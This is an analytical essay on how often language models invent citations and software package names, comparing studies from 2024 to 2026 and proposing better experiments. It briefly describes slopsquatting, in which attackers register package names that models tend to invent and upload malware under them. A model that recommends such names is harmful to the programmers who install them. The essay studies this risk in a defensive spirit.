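The number of invented references that cause trouble depends on how many references people ask models for, what share the models invent, and what share of the inventions people fail to remove. Here is an illustrative case in which the rate of invention halves and use quadruples:

| Illustrative figures | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| References that models supply | 10 million | 40 million |
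| Share invented | 10% | 5% |
| Invented references | 1 million | 2 million |
| Share that users fail to remove | 20% | 20% |
| Fakes in finished documents | 200,000 | 400,000 |

The number of fakes has doubled even though the models have become twice as reliable. The fabrication rate would have to fall to 2.5% to keep the number level. If users also trusted the better models more and missed 30% of the fakes instead of 20%, the second year's total of missed fakes would be 600,000.

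The 5% in the second year is also an average, and rates can differ widely between models. Suppose a new model produces half of the references and invents 0.5% of them, while older models produce the other half and invent 9.5%. The average is 5%, but the older models produce 95% of the fakes. Someone who tested only the new model would conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

Some evidence supports each part of this explanation. Use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Nadia Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. In science, Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of invented references in the fields that used language models most.

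Many people also use models that are far from the best. When Walters and Wilder published their study, GPT-3.5 was free and GPT-4 cost $20 a month, so people who didn't pay got a model that invented citations at three times GPT-4's rate. Most of the US cases in Charlotin's database involve people without a lawyer. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), says it is no wonder that people who can't afford representation depend on free or low-cost AI tools. Such tools may not search the web before they answer, and their users often have no legal database for checking citations.

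People who could check citations often don't. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify AI-generated citations, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them. Having another model check the citations is not a safe substitute unless it can look up the reference. In *GhostCite*'s tests, models averaged 38% accuracy when judging whether citations were valid, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

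Publication delay is probably the main reason the audits differ from Queen and Zou's results. Biomedical papers typically appear 100 to 200 days after submission, so most of those published by mid-February 2026 were submitted before mid-November 2025. Their authors couldn't have used the models that Queen and Zou tested this autumn. The audits are strong evidence that better models in 2024 and 2025 did not stop the spread of fake references, but they contain no evidence about the newest models. Any effect of those models should start to appear in papers published in 2027.

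### Invented packages

Programmers install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code may tell the programmer to install a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent, upload malicious code under one of them and wait for somebody to install it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

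*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study to measure how often models invent software packages. It used 576,000 code samples from 16 models. The models named 2.23 million packages, 19.7% of which didn't exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models, all of them versions of GPT, and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

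Models often repeated the same fake package names. Spracklen and colleagues reran prompts that had produced a fake name ten times each, and 43% of the names came back every time, while 39% never did. Names that a model repeats reliably are more useful to an attacker.

Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). Churilov checked the package names against the live registries in November and counted a name as invented if the package did not exist when the model wrote it.

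| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Responses with an invented package | Responses without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages by mention and the lowest by response, mainly because it returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts. Of its responses that contained code, about 3.1% had an invented package, which is in the middle of the group.

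The five models average about 4.5%, less than a quarter of the 19.7% that Spracklen and colleagues found across all their models, but only slightly below the 5.2% they found for commercial models. Most of the fall from 19.7% comes from open models, since DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new group, did about as well as the commercial models. None of the five beat the 3.59% that GPT-4 Turbo scored in the earlier study. This fits Queen and Zou's conclusion that the package problem has lessened but not disappeared.

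### Limits of the comparison

The two studies used the same prompts but found package names in different ways. Spracklen and colleagues took names from installation commands and then asked the model twice which packages the task needed. They decided against taking names from import statements, the lines in which a program loads the code it uses, because the name in an import statement can differ from the package's name. Churilov took names from both import statements and installation commands, and didn't ask the models for lists of packages.

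Spracklen and colleagues collected nearly four package names per sample, whereas Churilov's figures imply between 0.5 and 0.9 per response. A model that has to list every package it might need will probably name more obscure ones, so the 2024 method may give higher rates for the same model. If so, the newer models have improved even less than the figures suggest. But checking import statements can also produce false alarms. An earlier version of Churilov's study reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, and the largest correction since then was to stop counting correct import statements as hallucinations when their names differ from the package's name. Churilov's list of such names is incomplete, so some false alarms probably remain. Because errors are possible in both directions, the closeness of 3.63% and 3.59% shouldn't be given much weight.

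The rates also depend on the models and settings tested. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, and ran the two Claude models without extended thinking. The test didn't include OpenAI's flagship, and all five models are older than the leading models of late 2026. DeepSeek's service may have switched to a different model during the test. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so models may have trained on them, which would make the rates look too low.

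Models still invent packages much more often when they are small or writing in a less common programming language. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four languages. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 36% of the Python packages it named, compared with 13% for a version with 6.7 billion. In Rust, which has less code for models to learn from, the rates were 49% for the smaller version and 45% for the larger.

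None of these tests measures harm in actual use, and there is little evidence of such harm from invented packages. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, within about six months. One of the 25 is known to have contained malware. If every invented name were equally common, only about one package mention in 2,000 would have been a name that somebody later registered. But an attacker would choose the common names. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

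Churilov's list of those shared names accidentally became public in April, which allowed a test of whether publicity attracts attackers. People registered the published names no more often than comparable unpublished ones, though the groups were too small to detect anything but a large effect. The models also still suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it, which is a more immediate concern.

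### Why packages improved less

Invented package names have declined less than invented citations, partly because they were rarer to begin with. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations in Walters and Wilder's test but only 5.8% of package names in the test by Spracklen and colleagues. The lower starting rate can't be the whole explanation, because the best models now invent almost no citations on the old prompts, while the rate of invented package names has levelled off at around 4%.

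One likely reason is that a model has more freedom in choosing citations than packages. When a student asks for five sources on Stonehenge, the model can cite the five it knows best. A programming task, however, often requires a particular package. Spracklen and colleagues found that models that invented packages less often drew on a smaller set of packages, which suggests that sticking to familiar names helps when the task allows it.

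Some package errors may also come from the training data. Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts often call a package by an informal name, and that models from different companies learn the same mistake from the same pages. This would explain the 104 shared names, just over half of which are one character away from a real package. It would also explain why so many fake names return every time. More training data of the same kind wouldn't correct these errors, and a model that abstained only when its answers differed would miss them.

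Yet models can often recognise their own inventions. When Spracklen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether packages it had named were valid, about 89% of the names it called valid were real, and it recognised about 89% of the real ones. So its code included package names that it might have rejected if asked. This looks like the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe. Training that penalised invented names might reduce it.

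Developers may have had less reason to provide that training, because a fake package causes less embarrassment than a fake citation and usually produces an error message within seconds. Coding agents, which run the code they write, can see that message and try another name. Churilov's test excluded these agents, so their users may get fewer invented packages than the table suggests. Companies may have decided that this was good enough, but they have published nothing to confirm it.

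The obvious remedy is to look names up, and *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented packages by monitoring names as the model writes them. But a lookup shows only that a package exists, so it will approve an invented name that an attacker has already registered. Fake works entering Google Scholar create a similar problem for citations, although a fake reference can't run malicious code on the reader's computer.

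### What would settle it

Nobody has published a test of invented citations and invented packages on the same current models under the same conditions. Researchers could give both tasks to perhaps ten models, including free and small ones, with and without access to search. The models would search scholarly databases for citations and registries for packages. The prompts should be new, and half of each set should concern recent or obscure subjects, so that neither task is easier because its subjects are better known. The models should be free to reply that they don't know a suitable source or package.

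Researchers should record the share of names that were invented, the number of names per answer and the share of requests the model declined. They should check every name against copies of the databases saved before the test, so that later registrations and copied references can't make a fake look real. They should also check that each real paper or package suits the request, because a model could avoid inventing anything by always naming something famous.

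If models invented packages more often than papers when they couldn't look either up, but almost never invented either when they could, the difference would come from what the models remember, and developers could fix it with tools they already have. If models still often invented packages with lookup, they would be failing to use the registry or ignoring what they found there. If the two rates were similar without lookup, the apparent gap would mostly reflect differences in the models, prompts and counting methods used in current studies.

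The harm that inventions cause in use has to be measured separately. Zhao and colleagues could repeat their audit on papers submitted after autumn 2026 and ask a sample of authors which model they used and whether it could search. PyPI and npm could count how often people try to install packages that don't exist, and compare the most common names with those that models invent. This would show how many invented packages programmers try to install, which tests of a model alone can't measure.
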